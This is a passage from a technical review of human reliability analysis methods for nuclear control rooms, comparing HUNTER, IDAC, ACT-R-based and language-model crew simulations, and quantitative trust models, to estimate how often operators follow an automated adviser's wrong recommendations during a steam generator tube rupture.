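| 1,200 | 1,800 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2,800 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0 | Task fails | Task fails |

The calculation is automatic but not very realistic. The diagnosis HEP rises a hundredfold when the time left falls to 30 minutes, then stays the same until there is too little time to complete the task. Under this rule, an operator with one minute left for a 50-second diagnosis is as reliable as one with half an hour.

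The analyst still chooses the stress multiplier, but its effect changes more smoothly. Drawing on studies of stress hormones, Park and colleagues have stress build up over 60 minutes and fade over the 180 minutes after the task. A multiplier of 2 reaches only 1.65 in a task that takes 200 seconds and 1.78 in one that takes 600. When tasks overlap or follow one another, the software multiplies their stress effects. This is the closest HUNTER comes to a memory of what the operator has been through, and it replaces part of the work that worksheet users do when they assign levels of dependence.

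Fitness for duty follows a fatigue curve fitted to accident and injury data by hours on shift. The other five PSFs stay fixed unless the analyst changes them. These include all four PSFs under which a worksheet user might account for an adviser, so an analyst who did the same in HUNTER 2 would still get a fixed score.

### A tube rupture and a plant startup

In the 2022 report, Boring and colleagues simulated the first part of a tube rupture. The simulated operator began with a procedure for abnormal conditions, moved to the general emergency procedure and stopped after identifying the ruptured generator. The inputs were the procedure steps, the GOMS-HRA times and plant readings recorded in earlier sessions with real crews. No live plant simulation responded to the operator's actions, so the feedback described above was missing.

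They ran three conditions 1,000 times each. In the basic one, the simulated operator took 391 seconds on average. The other two multiplied the time for every small action by 1.664 or 2.416 to represent a more complex accident, and averaged 655 and 951 seconds. Real crews in the International HRA Empirical Study had taken about 370 seconds to reach the same point in the basic version and 894 in the version with failed radiation readings. The basic result is encouraging because the step times came from a different simulator. The agreement between 951 and 894 seconds adds little, since the 2.416 multiplier is the ratio of the two crew times (894 divided by 370).

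The simulation produced times but no HEPs. If a task has a deadline, an analyst can still estimate an HEP from the time distribution by counting the runs that miss the deadline. But this simulation covered only the subject of recommendation 1. Stopping the pressure reduction and shutting off the injection come later, in a procedure that the simulation did not include.

HUNTER 3's published example is a plant startup in Rancor, with 500 runs in each of eight conditions. Without time pressure or a parallel second task, simulated operators of normal experience completed 69 per cent of runs and inexperienced ones completed 6 per cent. Time pressure raised these figures to 81 and 48 per cent, probably because faster operators reached a critical step, latching the turbine to prepare it to run, while the plant was still ready for it. If the reactor trips before that step, the simulated operator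 does not go back and try again. Boring and colleagues think a real plant would have higher completion rates, and call the model "very simple".

An earlier startup test supports the same conclusion. The simulated operator finished 404 of 500 runs. It made 10 errors in 8,078 actions and 20 in 23,824 checks, both close to the error rate of 0.001 that the developers set. Those 30 errors could explain at most 30 of the 96 unfinished runs, so most of them must have failed for another reason, such as lack of time.

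### What adding trust would take

None of the published lists of PSFs for HUNTER includes trust. The 2016 demonstration used only complexity, and Park and colleagues give the eight SPAR-H factors for HUNTER 2. The 2024 guide describes the simulated operator by type, such as novice or expert, and by condition, such as hours on shift. Overconfidence, which is part of fitness for duty, comes closest to trust, but the automatic version of fitness for duty uses only fatigue data.

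HUNTER as published therefore cannot estimate the probability that an operator accepts recommendation 4. If the advice is not part of the procedure, the simulated operator never receives it and keeps lowering the pressure until the procedure's condition is met. If the analyst writes the advice into the procedure as a step, the operator follows it, apart from an occasional slip. *The HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Tool* (Boring, Ulrich and colleagues, 2022), an overview of HUNTER 2, explains that the decision-making function is switched off and that the model assumes operators follow procedures by rote.

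Making trust a ninth multiplier would not solve this. A high stress multiplier makes an error more likely at any step, whereas high trust makes an error more likely when the advice is wrong and less likely when it is right. One multiplier cannot represent both effects of trust, so the simulated operator must be able to accept or reject the advice.

The following is a construction with invented numbers, and nobody has built it into HUNTER. It has three parts:

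- **A state variable.** The individual module stores a level of trust, T, between 0 and 1, and carries it from step to step. It starts at 0.5.
- **A branch.** At each recommendation the operator accepts the advice unchecked with probability T/2, and otherwise checks the gauges first. An operator who checks them rejects advice that they contradict, barring a misreading.
- **An update rule.** If the advice seemed right, T moves a tenth of the way towards 1. If it seemed wrong, T halves.

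Three good recommendations raise T from 0.5 to 0.64, so the operator accepts recommendation 4 unchecked with probability 0.32. Misreading the gauge adds almost nothing, because its basic HEP is 0.001. If, after accepting it, the operator sees the level in B rising and blames the adviser, T falls to 0.32 and the probability of accepting recommendation 5 is 0.16. If the operator suspects nothing, T rises to 0.67 and the probability is 0.34.

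HUNTER could supply much of the context for this calculation. With a suitable plant model, it would track the level in B. It would also account for the time the operator spends checking, because looking for a reading typically takes about 8 seconds and sometimes 30, leaving less time for everything else. Rancor has settings for false readings, including the steam generator level, and one earlier version had an operator support system for experiments on whether one error leads to another. HUNTER's developers designed the PSF code so that other researchers could replace it.

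The update rule depends on how a recommendation seemed to the operator, which is hard to model. The analyst knows that recommendation 4 is wrong, but the operator has to find out. The model therefore needs a rule for what the operator notices and how the operator explains it. The developers left out this kind of thinking to keep HUNTER simple. An analyst could use a fixed probability of noticing instead, but that would add another number without data behind it.

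### Task-level multipliers at every step

SPAR-H's multipliers were set for whole tasks, such as isolating a generator, but HUNTER applies them to steps as small as reading a single gauge. It may do so dozens of times in one task.

The developers answer that GOMS-HRA takes the basic HEPs for the steps from THERP, which has tables for small tasks, and not from SPAR-H. In the 2016 report, Boring and colleagues also argue that a dynamic model has to work at the level of steps, because conditions change within a task and stress carries over from one part to the next. The 2023 paper adds that a valve left closed at one step can quickly change the plant and complicate everything that follows.

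This is a convincing case for simulating steps, but it does not establish that the old multipliers are valid for them. When errors are rare, applying the multipliers to each step causes limited distortion. Thirty independent steps with an HEP of 0.001 give a 3 per cent chance of at least one error. Multiplying each HEP by 10 raises that to 26 per cent, roughly the same as multiplying the error probability for the whole task by 10. The number of steps is a bigger problem. If the analyst divides the same work into sixty steps with the same HEP, the 3 per cent becomes almost 6 per cent.

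The stress rule is even more sensitive to how the analyst divides the work. If ten minutes of work is modeled as one 600-second task with a multiplier of 2, the stress effect reaches 1.78. Splitting the same work into three consecutive 200-second tasks with the same multiplier gives an effect of 1.65 for each task. Because the software multiplies these effects together, the total could approach 4.5, less any stress that has faded in the meantime.

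The developers concede much of this. In the overview of HUNTER 2, Boring and colleagues write that the aggregation from steps to a human failure event "is not clearly understood", and the tube-rupture study reported times partly for that reason. An analyst can avoid adding up step HEPs by counting the runs in which the plant itself ends in a failed state, which is closer to what a PRA needs. The count then depends on how well the simulated operator recovers from mistakes. A simulated operator who never tries again to latch a turbine would probably not reconsider a decision to follow bad advice either, and the HEP would be too high.

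## The case for simulating how a crew thinks: IDAC and later cognitive models

IDAC is a cognitive model of a control-room crew. It consists largely of the rules that HUNTER leaves out, for what operators notice, how they explain it and what they do next. Chang and Mosleh (2007) presented it in a series of five papers about nuclear control rooms, *Cognitive modeling and dynamic probabilistic simulation of operating crew response*.

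IDAC is far more complicated than HUNTER. The main argument for it is that a cognitive model, if it works, gives both the probability that a crew accepts recommendation 4 and the reasons, while a worksheet gives only the probability. An engineer who wants to prevent the error needs the reasons more than the number.

### Information, decision and action

Each simulated crew member repeats the same cycle throughout the accident. The operator filters incoming information, such as an alarm, a gauge reading or a colleague's remark, then diagnoses the situation, decides what to do and acts. In the third paper, Chang and Mosleh give separate rules for a decision maker, an action taker and a consultant. In the tube rupture, the decision maker would conclude that generator B is leaking, and the action taker would close its valves.

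Fifty PSFs influence this cycle. Worksheet methods usually have ten or fewer, because an analyst can interpret a broad heading such as "stress" with some judgement. A computer needs each influence defined separately. The fifty factors fall into eleven groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Cognitive modes and tendencies | Attention, alertness, bias |
| Emotional arousal | Stress from pressure, conflict, frustration or uncertainty |
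| Strains and feelings | Felt shortage of time, task load, confidence in performance |
| Perception and appraisal | Familiarity of the situation, available help |
| Intrinsic characteristics | Self-confidence, problem-solving style |
| Memorised information | Knowledge, recent diagnoses and their results |
| Physical factors | Fatigue |
| Team-related factors | Cohesiveness, leadership |
| Organisational factors | Procedures, tools, control-room displays |
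| Environmental factors | Fire, blocked access |
| Conditioning events | Hidden faults that existed before the accident |

Factors are independent of others in the same group but not of those in other groups. Many alarms at once can make operators feel short of time, and the resulting stress can make them miss important readings. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, about 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later told investigators of wanting to throw the alarm panel away.

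Within each time step, influences in the simulation run in one direction, from perception through feelings and stress to attention and bias. Influences in the other direction take effect in the next step, which avoids circular equations. For example, a biased operator may overlook a reading and so have a different picture of the plant a moment later.

Each factor has a score from 0 to 10. Some scores come from questionnaires or directly from the simulation, and the software calculates the rest from other factors:

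score = G₁^u₁ × G₂^u₂ × … × [(1 − α) + 0.2α × M].

Each G is a main influence or a weighted average of several, and the exponents u add up to 1. M is a weighted average of minor influences, which can raise or lower the score by at most a fraction α. For example, how short of time the operator feels depends mainly on how close the plant seems to a dangerous state. If this perceived closeness scores 0, the operator feels no shortage of time. The alarms, the operator's self-confidence and a few other minor influences only adjust the result.

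### One path through a dynamic event tree

ADS-IDAC (ADS stands for Accident Dynamics Simulator) connects the simulated crew to a simulated plant. UCLA's *ADS-IDAC Overview* describes its main parts. A plant model calculates pressures, temperatures and water levels, and a control-panel module turns them into readings and alarms. The crew responds, and its actions change the plant. A scheduler coordinates these parts and builds a discrete dynamic event tree.

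An analyst draws the branches of an ordinary event tree in advance, whereas in a dynamic event tree the software creates a branch whenever one of its rules applies, then simulates each branch separately. Coyne (2009), in *A Predictive Model of Nuclear Power Plant Crew Decision-Making and Performance*, lists the kinds of branch in a version of ADS-IDAC developed for a doctoral dissertation. An operator may work through the procedure quickly or slowly, skip a step, rely on memorised information, form a belief about the plant or adjust a control by a different amount, and equipment may fail. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it.

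A tree is better than random sampling at finding rare failures. A batch of 500 HUNTER runs will probably miss a failure with a probability of 0.001, but a tree can include the failure once and assign it that probability. But trees grow very quickly. Twenty successive two-way branching points would produce more than a million paths. The developers therefore limit the software to a small set of general branching rules, which Coyne found were enough to reproduce a wide range of differences between crews.

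Diaconeasa and Mosleh (2018), in *Discrete Dynamic Event Tree Uncertainty Quantification*, calculated the probability of one path through a tube rupture. They used the harder scenario from the International HRA Empirical Study, in which a steam line breaks at the same time as the tube. The path runs as follows:

1. **Alarm.** The reactor shuts down automatically and emergency injection starts. The crew opens the general emergency procedure.
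2. **Information.** The valves on the steam lines close quickly, and the plant appears to have only a severe steam line break. The radiation readings that would reveal the other leak are missing.
3. **A missed opportunity.** At step 19, where a crew would normally recognise a tube rupture, this crew continues with the procedure.
4. **Diagnosis.** At step 21, the crew recognises the rupture from the water level in the steam generator and moves to the tube-rupture procedure.
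5. **Action.** The crew isolates the ruptured generator.

A crew that reasoned from its knowledge of the plant could have made the diagnosis before step 21, which would have put the crew on a different branch.

Diaconeasa and Mosleh multiplied the probabilities of the crew's decisions and actions from the start of injection to the isolation of the generator, and got an 87.8 per cent probability of success. Thirteen steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, would give about the same result. This figure applies to this path, which only one of the fourteen real crews took, so it is not a prediction of how many crews would succeed.

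They also gave the result an uncertainty range, with a lower bound of 82.7 per cent. They calculated the range from the variance of the HEPs that various HRA methods had estimated for the empirical study. It therefore depends on how much those methods' estimates differed and may not reflect the uncertainty in IDAC's own rules.

### Where an adviser could enter IDAC

Chang and Mosleh list decision aids, along with teammates, procedures and remote support centres, among the resources an operator may feel able to draw on. This factor, which they call Perception of Problem-Solving Resources, affects the operator's task load and sense of being short of time.

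As an invented example, suppose the danger to the plant scores 6, α is 0.3, and all six minor influences have equal weight and contribute 5 each. The operator's felt shortage of time is then 6. If an adviser raises the operator's score for available help from 5 to 9, the felt shortage falls by 4 per cent, to 5.76, whether the adviser is right or wrong. The calculation does not determine whether the operator follows the advice.

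IDAC's nine problem-solving strategies come closer to that decision. Chang and Mosleh give example scores for how complex each strategy seems and how responsible the operator feels for the result. These four are relevant to an adviser:

| Strategy | Complexity | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a spoken instruction | 2 | 1 |
| Follow a written procedure | 3 | 1 |
| Ask for advice | 6 | 4 |
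| Reason the problem out | 8 | 6 |

An analyst would have to decide whether following recommendation 4 is more like obeying a supervisor or consulting a colleague. The choice matters because, as Chang and Mosleh note, some people prefer to hand over decisions that could have serious consequences. An operator might follow the adviser to avoid blame for a mistake, without trusting it much. This would be another case of reliance without trust, and IDAC has the elements needed to represent it.

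The adviser could also fill IDAC's consultant role, so that its recommendations reach the decision maker as information. The operator could then compare recommendation 4 with the pressure gauge. One IDAC factor represents whether the plant's responses confirm or contradict the operator's expectations. This factor influences confidence in performance, the feeling that a particular task is on track.

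Self-confidence is a separate factor, which Chang and Mosleh suggest estimating from years of experience. An experienced operator can have high self-confidence and still doubt that the present task is going well. If such an operator follows recommendation 4 and the level in B then rises unexpectedly, confidence in performance falls and uncertainty grows, so the operator will probably look for more information before accepting recommendation 5.

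Lee and See's account of reliance compares self-confidence with trust, and IDAC has only one side of that comparison. None of its fifty factors is trust in an instrument, a teammate or an aid. Several come close:

- Tool Adequacy and Quality covers software, but it describes how good a tool is, which is trustworthiness.
- The assessment of leadership includes the reliability of the decision maker, who is a person.
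- The assessment of team cohesiveness includes a willingness to sacrifice the right judgement to keep the team together.
- Bias means strong confidence despite contradictory evidence, and a "recognized authority" can cause it.

Of these factors, bias is the most promising. An operator who follows recommendation 4 against a working gauge fits the definition well, and a crew might well come to regard a good adviser as an authority. But the bias score isn't linked to the adviser's record. The third and fourth papers describe how the factors affect behaviour. Because the model has no trust score, trust can affect a decision only through another factor or through a rule about a particular source.

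Chang and Mosleh leave out learning and other slow influences because the accidents they model last a few hours at most. This omission is harmless if trust hardly changes during an accident. The model's memory of recent diagnoses, actions and results could record that recommendations 1 to 3 were right, but an analyst would still have to add a link from that memory to the decision on recommendation 4.

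With this addition, a dynamic event tree could separate the reasons for accepting recommendation 5. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of operators follow recommendation 4. Of these, 40 per cent see the level rise, blame the adviser and then follow recommendation 5 with a probability of 0.1. The other 60 per cent suspect nothing and follow it with a probability of 0.4. The probability of following both is 0.3 × (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4), or 0.084. If a clearer display doubled the share who noticed the problem and blamed the adviser, that probability would fall to 0.048. A worksheet user could reduce the interface multiplier for the better display, but would have to guess the size of the reduction.

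### ACT-R: simulating memory and attention

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) is a cognitive architecture, a general computer model of human thinking. IDAC uses scores for conditions such as stress, whereas ACT-R simulates smaller processes, including finding an item on a screen, retrieving a fact from memory, choosing the next step and moving a hand. Errors can arise when a memory decays or attention shifts. Modellers used to write the code for every task by hand, which made ACT-R impractical for large procedures, but language models can now generate the code.

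Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cognitive-Mechanistic Human Reliability Analysis Framework*, combined ACT-R with the NRC's worksheet method, IDHEAS-ECA. In their framework, COGMIF, a simulated operator built in ACT-R works through scenarios from a simulator of a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. Because many detailed runs would take too much computing, they trained a neural network called TimeGAN on the ACT-R results and used it to generate more data. The combined data informed the IDHEAS-ECA assessment, which produced the human error probabilities. They also compared the results with SPAR-H and used a Bayesian network to identify which features of the procedures contributed most to the risk.

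The extra data make the estimates smoother but add no evidence about people, because TimeGAN learned from simulated operators. If ACT-R's simulated operators read a display too quickly, the synthetic operators will too. Xiao and colleagues list memory retrieval, reasoning through a procedure, perception and movement as mental processes, but not trust in an adviser.

The system in *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to advice because it is designed to guide operators through procedures on the screens of a digital control room. It maps each written instruction to the necessary clicks, and an ACT-R "cognitive twin" of the operator simulates them to estimate how long the work will take and how demanding it will be. Another component uses a language model to estimate the probability of a cognitive error. If the combined risk is high, a "safety gate" limits the system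 to suggestions that a person has to approve.

The test was a reactor shutdown in a full-scale simulator of the HTR-PM600, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. The participants were graduate students, three according to the description of the experiment but six according to the discussion of the results. The procedure required a lot of screen navigation, including 11 consecutive interactions at one point. The twin's workload score for the busiest of the three operator roles was 55.8 out of 100, against 33.3 and 36.7 for the others. Xiao and colleagues report that the simulated times closely matched the students' recorded cursor movements, but they do not report a human error probability.

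The twin calculates the median time, but the spread around the median comes from NRC guidance, which recommends a lognormal distribution with a shape parameter of 0.28. With this value, a crew that has 1.5 times the median time available runs out of time in about 7 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for a value of 0.5. For a crew with little time to spare, the assumed spread could therefore matter as much as the cognitive model.

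NuHF-Claw has no variable for the operator's trust in it. Its twin simulates an operator who carries out the suggested clicks, while its safety gate relies on a person to reject bad suggestions. The gate provides little protection if the operator has come to approve every suggestion. If the twin could also reject suggestions, it would help designers find out when operators are likely to start approving everything.

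### Language models as the crew

A newer approach replaces the written rules with language models. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to play three members of a control-room crew. Each agent's prompt describes the crew member's knowledge, duties, rank and typical behaviour under stress, including any tendency to defer to authority. In each round, the researchers add the latest plant events to a shared conversation, and the three agents read it and reply in order of rank. At the end of the simulation, another language-model agent scores the conversation.

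The group simulated the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. At Three Mile Island, the crew held on to a wrong diagnosis for 138 minutes. At Chernobyl, in 1986, the deputy chief engineer pressured the operators to continue a dangerous test. The group ran the Three Mile Island simulation 30 times and the Chernobyl simulation 20 times. After they excluded runs with incomplete scores, 10 of 23 Three Mile Island runs and 10 of 19 Chernobyl runs met all their criteria for resembling the real event. The table shows the averages for those 20 runs.

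| Measure | Three Mile Island: simulated | Three Mile Island: historical | Chernobyl: simulated | Chernobyl: historical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correct diagnosis or recovery action | 134.8 minutes | 138 minutes | Never | Never |
| Incorrect procedural decisions | 28.9% | About 36% | 8.3% | 0–15% |
| Suppressed concerns | 100% | About 100% | 100% | About 100% |
| Runs in which pressure passed down the ranks | 5 of 10 | Yes | 10 of 10 | Yes |

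These figures look better than they are because the rate of incorrect decisions was one of the criteria for choosing the 20 runs, so it had to come out fairly close to the historical figure. Across all the usable runs, it ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in both accidents. Every run that failed the criteria failed on this measure. Xiao and colleagues blame the scoring agent and suggest written scoring rules or review by human experts.

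The diagnosis time is much more stable, at 130 to 140 minutes in every usable run, but a "moderator" agent helped keep it there by comparing each round with the historical record. If a crew member solved the problem too early or challenged a superior too strongly, the moderator sent that agent a private correction before the next round. The plant events also followed the historical timeline. In pilot runs without the moderator, agents reached the diagnosis or began to recover the plant substantially earlier. The match with 138 minutes therefore shows that researchers can steer the agents to reproduce a known accident, but an analyst studying a future accident has no historical record to give the moderator.

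TEAM-SimHRA has no automated adviser and no trust variable. An adviser would be simple to add, because its recommendations could go into the shared conversation. Each agent reads the whole conversation before replying, so the record of recommendations 1 to 3 could influence its response to recommendation 4 without a rule for updating trust. The analyst could count how often the agents followed the adviser, but would have no trust score to inspect.

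### Causal explanation and unmeasured parameters

IDAC's explanations depend on many weights. Chang and Mosleh's summary of the links between factors has about eighty entries. The felt shortage of time alone requires six independent numbers: α and five of the six weights, with the sixth fixed because the weights add up to 1. Chang and Mosleh say that the links reflect their current knowledge and that many assumptions still need testing.

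Data from real crews can help, but fourteen crews are too few to determine eighty weights, because many combinations of weights would fit the same results. With one combination, operators might miss the rising level because stress narrows their attention, while with another they might see it and explain it away. Both could give the right number of failures in the original scenario but very different predictions for a new display. A correct HEP is therefore weak evidence that the simulated reasons for failure are correct.

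Developers have responded partly by simplifying IDAC. The worked example in Chang and Mosleh's fifth paper uses a reduced version. Coyne discusses the factors in the 2009 software under six headings: memory, thresholds for activating beliefs, preferences for goals and strategies, perceived time pressure, information load and the condition of the plant. Coyne also calibrated the model with data from real crews. A smaller model is easier to calibrate, but it loses some of the detail that IDAC was built to capture.

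Worksheet multipliers are no better founded than IDAC for an AI adviser, and the interface multiplier combines attention, interpretation and willingness to defer. IDAC at least separates these influences, so researchers can test each one. For example, when crews receive wrong advice in a training simulator, researchers could record who looked at the gauge and how they explained the reading.

Some uses of a cognitive model do not need precise weights. An analyst can search the dynamic event tree for paths on which a crew might follow both wrong recommendations, then check whether each path is plausible. If a path depends on the crew not seeing the level in B, the designers can improve the display whether the path's probability is 0.01 or 0.05. Finding such paths seems to be the best reason to use IDAC to study automated advice. The case for using its numerical HEPs is much weaker while the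 weights are uncertain and the model omits trust.

Language models make the parameter problem harder to see. In TEAM-SimHRA, the prompt takes the place of a table of eighty weights. If describing an operator as "experienced" instead of "cautious" changes how often the agent accepts recommendation 4, the choice of adjective is a parameter, and someone has to justify it. The language model also has billions of parameters of its own, which were not fitted to control-room behaviour. An agent may give a sensible reason for accepting the advice, but that reason may not have caused the decision.

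### Does a language model defer as an operator does?

TEAM-SimHRA provides some evidence that it does not. In the Three Mile Island runs, the moderator most often corrected agents for dropping the wrong diagnosis in favour of a more rational one. This happened mainly between 90 and 120 minutes, when the evidence against the wrong diagnosis was strongest. Xiao and colleagues think current language models generally behave this way in such roles. If they are right, unmoderated agents would probably reject recommendation 4 more readily than real operators, and an HEP based on those agents would be too low.

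The moderated agents may have the opposite fault, because they suppressed concerns in every usable run of both accidents, whereas real crews vary. The fourteen crews in the harder tube rupture, for example, split evenly. Both accidents are famous examples of teams that failed to correct themselves. Testing whether the agents can recognise when to object would require a case in which a real operator spoke up and the crew changed course.

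Deference to a superior may also be a poor guide to deference to an adviser. At Chernobyl, the operators faced a deputy chief engineer with authority over them. An adviser has no rank, and an operator might follow it because it has been right before, because checking takes time or because following it feels safer than being personally responsible. An agent that imitates the Chernobyl operators' obedience could still misrepresent all three reasons.

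Researchers could fairly easily compare real crews with language-model agents by giving both the five recommendations, with the same gauges and time limits, and varying whether the first three were right. If good early advice made both groups more likely to accept recommendation 4 by similar amounts, the agents would be useful for exploring other scenarios. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with other language models, since TEAM-SimHRA used only one and models differ in how closely they follow a role. Xiao and colleagues expect more capable models to need less moderation. Such models may follow their roles more closely, but they may also detect the adviser's errors even sooner.

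## The case for modelling trust itself

Trust modellers start with a trust score, which IDAC and the language-model agents lack. The equation that produces the score usually has four to six parameters, far fewer than IDAC has weights, and researchers can check its output by asking people how much they trust the system.

Such an equation could also replace the invented update rule in the HUNTER extension sketched earlier.

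### Inertia in a juice plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published an influential early equation for trust in 1992, based on the pasteurisation experiment mentioned earlier. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could leave each on automatic or control it by hand. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that the experiment had 10 training trials followed by 50 experimental ones, with pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. The ratings rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

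Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the equation with its fitted coefficients. If T is trust, F the size of the fault and P the plant's performance as a percentage, then

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1).

F is 0 when there is no fault and 4 for the largest fault in the experiment. With performance steady at 80 per cent and no faults, trust settles at 9.1. The table shows how trust changes after the largest fault if performance stays at 80 per cent. In practice a fault would probably also reduce output, and trust would fall further.

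| Trial | Fault lasts one trial | Fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| Eventually | 9.1 | 5.0 |

Trust has inertia, because each value depends partly on the one before. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials. The coefficients suggest the inertia is fairly weak after a brief fault, since only 17 per cent of the initial drop remains one trial later.

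Lee and Moray also tried adding values from two and three trials back, but this did not improve the fit. The previous trust rating already reflects earlier events, whose influence is multiplied by 0.57 with each trial, so the result does not mean that participants forgot everything older than one trial.

The equation sets no upper limit on trust, so at 100 per cent performance trust settles at 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that there is no explanation of why trust should be a weighted sum of these quantities, and that the equation's inputs are specific to one experiment.

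Raeth and Reising ran into the second problem when they adapted the equation for fighter pilots. They simulated a three-hour mission in 12-second steps, with two failures of the pilot's decision aid. An experienced pilot's trust fell to 46 per cent of its maximum in the first failure and 45 per cent in the second. To get these figures, they had to add a term for danger and guess a fault score for complete failure, and they had no trust ratings from pilots to compare with the results. They also kept the coefficient of 0.570, which Lee and Moray had estimated for a whole production trial. The original data do not show how much trust carries over from one 12-second step to the next. An analyst who used the equation in a simulation of a tube rupture would have the same difficulty.

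### Trust against self-confidence

Lee and Moray's 1992 equation gives a level of trust but not a decision. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, added the decision. Decision field theory, which they started from, describes how a preference builds up while a person deliberates. Their operator can leave a plant on automatic or take manual control, and at each step the model makes four calculations:

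1. **Belief.** The operator's belief about the automation, B, moves towards its true capability, C: B(n) = B(n−1) + [C(n−1) − B(n−1)] / b₁. If b₁ is 1, the interface shows the capability perfectly and belief catches up in one step. A higher b₁ means a less informative interface.
2. **Trust.** Trust follows belief with a delay: T(n) = (1−s)T(n−1) + sB(n) + noise. The smaller s is, the greater the inertia.
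3. **Preference.** Preference is trust minus self-confidence: P(n) = T(n) − SC(n). Self-confidence follows the same two equations, with the operator's manual capability in place of the automation's.
4. **Choice.** The operator switches to manual when P falls below −θ and back to automatic when P rises above θ. Between these limits, the operator stays in the current mode.

Suppose that belief and trust both start at 1, self-confidence is fixed at 0.75, and the automation's capability suddenly drops to 0.3. With s = 0.5, b₁ = 2, θ = 0.27 and no noise, the calculation runs as follows:

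| Step | Belief | Trust | Preference | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.250 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.825 | 0.075 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.650 | −0.100 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.388 | 0.519 | −0.231 | Automatic |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.431 | −0.319 | Manual |

By step 2 the operator trusts the automation less than their own ability, but they do not take over until step 4. With a poor interface (b₁ = 10), they would take over at step 15. A designer can use this comparison to estimate how much a clearer display would help.

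The threshold also affects the return to automatic. If the automation recovers completely, trust climbs back towards 1, but this operator would need a trust of more than 1.02 to switch back. Without noise, the operator therefore stays in manual while self-confidence remains at 0.75. An operator who did badly by hand would lose self-confidence and could then return to automatic.

The model fits the tube rupture only loosely, because Gao and Lee modelled a choice of control mode and the adviser makes separate recommendations. If each recommendation counts as one step, the operator in the table follows recommendation 4, sees that it was wrong, and still follows recommendation 5, because one wrong recommendation leaves preference above zero.

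Noise turns this fixed result into a probability. If the noise in trust has a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that preference is below the switching point is close to zero at step 1, about 6 per cent at step 2, 37 per cent at step 3 and 66 per cent at step 4.

The published noise value needs correcting first. Gao and Lee print a variance of 0.1 for the noise in trust and set θ at 1.9 times the standard deviation of the noise in preference. These give a θ of 0.85, but the θ they print is 0.27. That value corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1 for the noise in trust, and so a variance of 0.01. They probably printed the standard deviation as the variance. If an analyst used the printed variance with θ = 0.27, the chance of being past the switching point at step 1 would be 14 per cent.

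### How much of the fit comes from trust

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from another pasteurisation experiment, in which 24 people completed 38 four-minute trials. Some heard sounds linked to the state of the plant and others heard meaningless noise. Faults affected either the automatic or the manual controls, in different orders. Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 of the trials and compared how long real and simulated operators stayed on automatic. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in the four conditions.

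Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so the percentages measure how well the model describes this experiment and may overstate how well it would predict another. They ask for tests on a wider range of tasks.

They also changed one parameter at a time in the condition with informative sound and manual faults first, where the chosen values gave a fit of 79 per cent.

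| Change | Meaning | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | Trust equals current belief, plus noise | 77% |
| s = 0 | Trust ignores the automation's capability | 38% |
| b₁ = 1 | The operator sees the capability at once | 80% |
| b₁ = 100 | The operator can barely detect changes | 35% |
| θ = 0 | The operator switches at the slightest preference | 6% |
| θ = 0.7 | The operator almost never switches | 4% |

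Removing the inertia of trust worsens the fit by only two percentage points, and removing the delay in belief slightly improves it. Gao and Lee did not report removing both delays together, so some delay may still be necessary. The threshold matters far more, because participants tended to spend a whole trial in one mode. A model of how people change their minds might therefore predict reliance almost as well with a much simpler account of trust.

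The participants' own ratings provide better evidence for the trust equation. The correlation between modelled trust and average reported trust ranged from 0.73 to 0.90. For self-confidence, the correlation was at least 0.82 in every condition except one, where it was 0.47, largely because one participant behaved very differently from the rest. These correlations do not establish whether either rating predicts what an operator will do.

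### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running count of good and bad experiences. They describe it with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

trust = α / (α + β).

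After a success, α rises by a weight w_s. After a failure, β rises by a weight w_f. The starting values of α and β represent the person's initial attitude, so the model has four parameters in all. (A misprint in Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues' review has β rising after a success, so an analyst should take the rule from the original paper.)

Suppose an operator starts with α = 8 and β = 2, and that w_s = 1 and w_f = 3. Trust is 8/10, or 0.80. One failure raises β to 5, and trust falls to 8/13, or 0.615. It takes 12 successes in a row to raise α to 20 and bring trust back to 20/25, or 0.80.

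The number of successes needed follows a simple formula:

(w_f / w_s) × trust / (1 − trust).

The number of successes needed to restore an operator's trust after a failure depends on the level of trust before the failure, but not on how long the operator has used the adviser. An operator whose trust was 0.80 needs 12 successes whether they have used the adviser ten times or a thousand, although the failure lowers trust much less after a thousand uses. An operator whose trust was 0.95 needs 57.

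In the model, a failure usually changes trust more than a success does, because w_f is larger than w_s for most people and because high trust has more room to fall than to rise. Even if both weights were 1, an operator at (8, 2) would lose 0.073 after a failure and gain only 0.018 after a success. A large drop after a failure is therefore not enough to show that people give failures extra weight.

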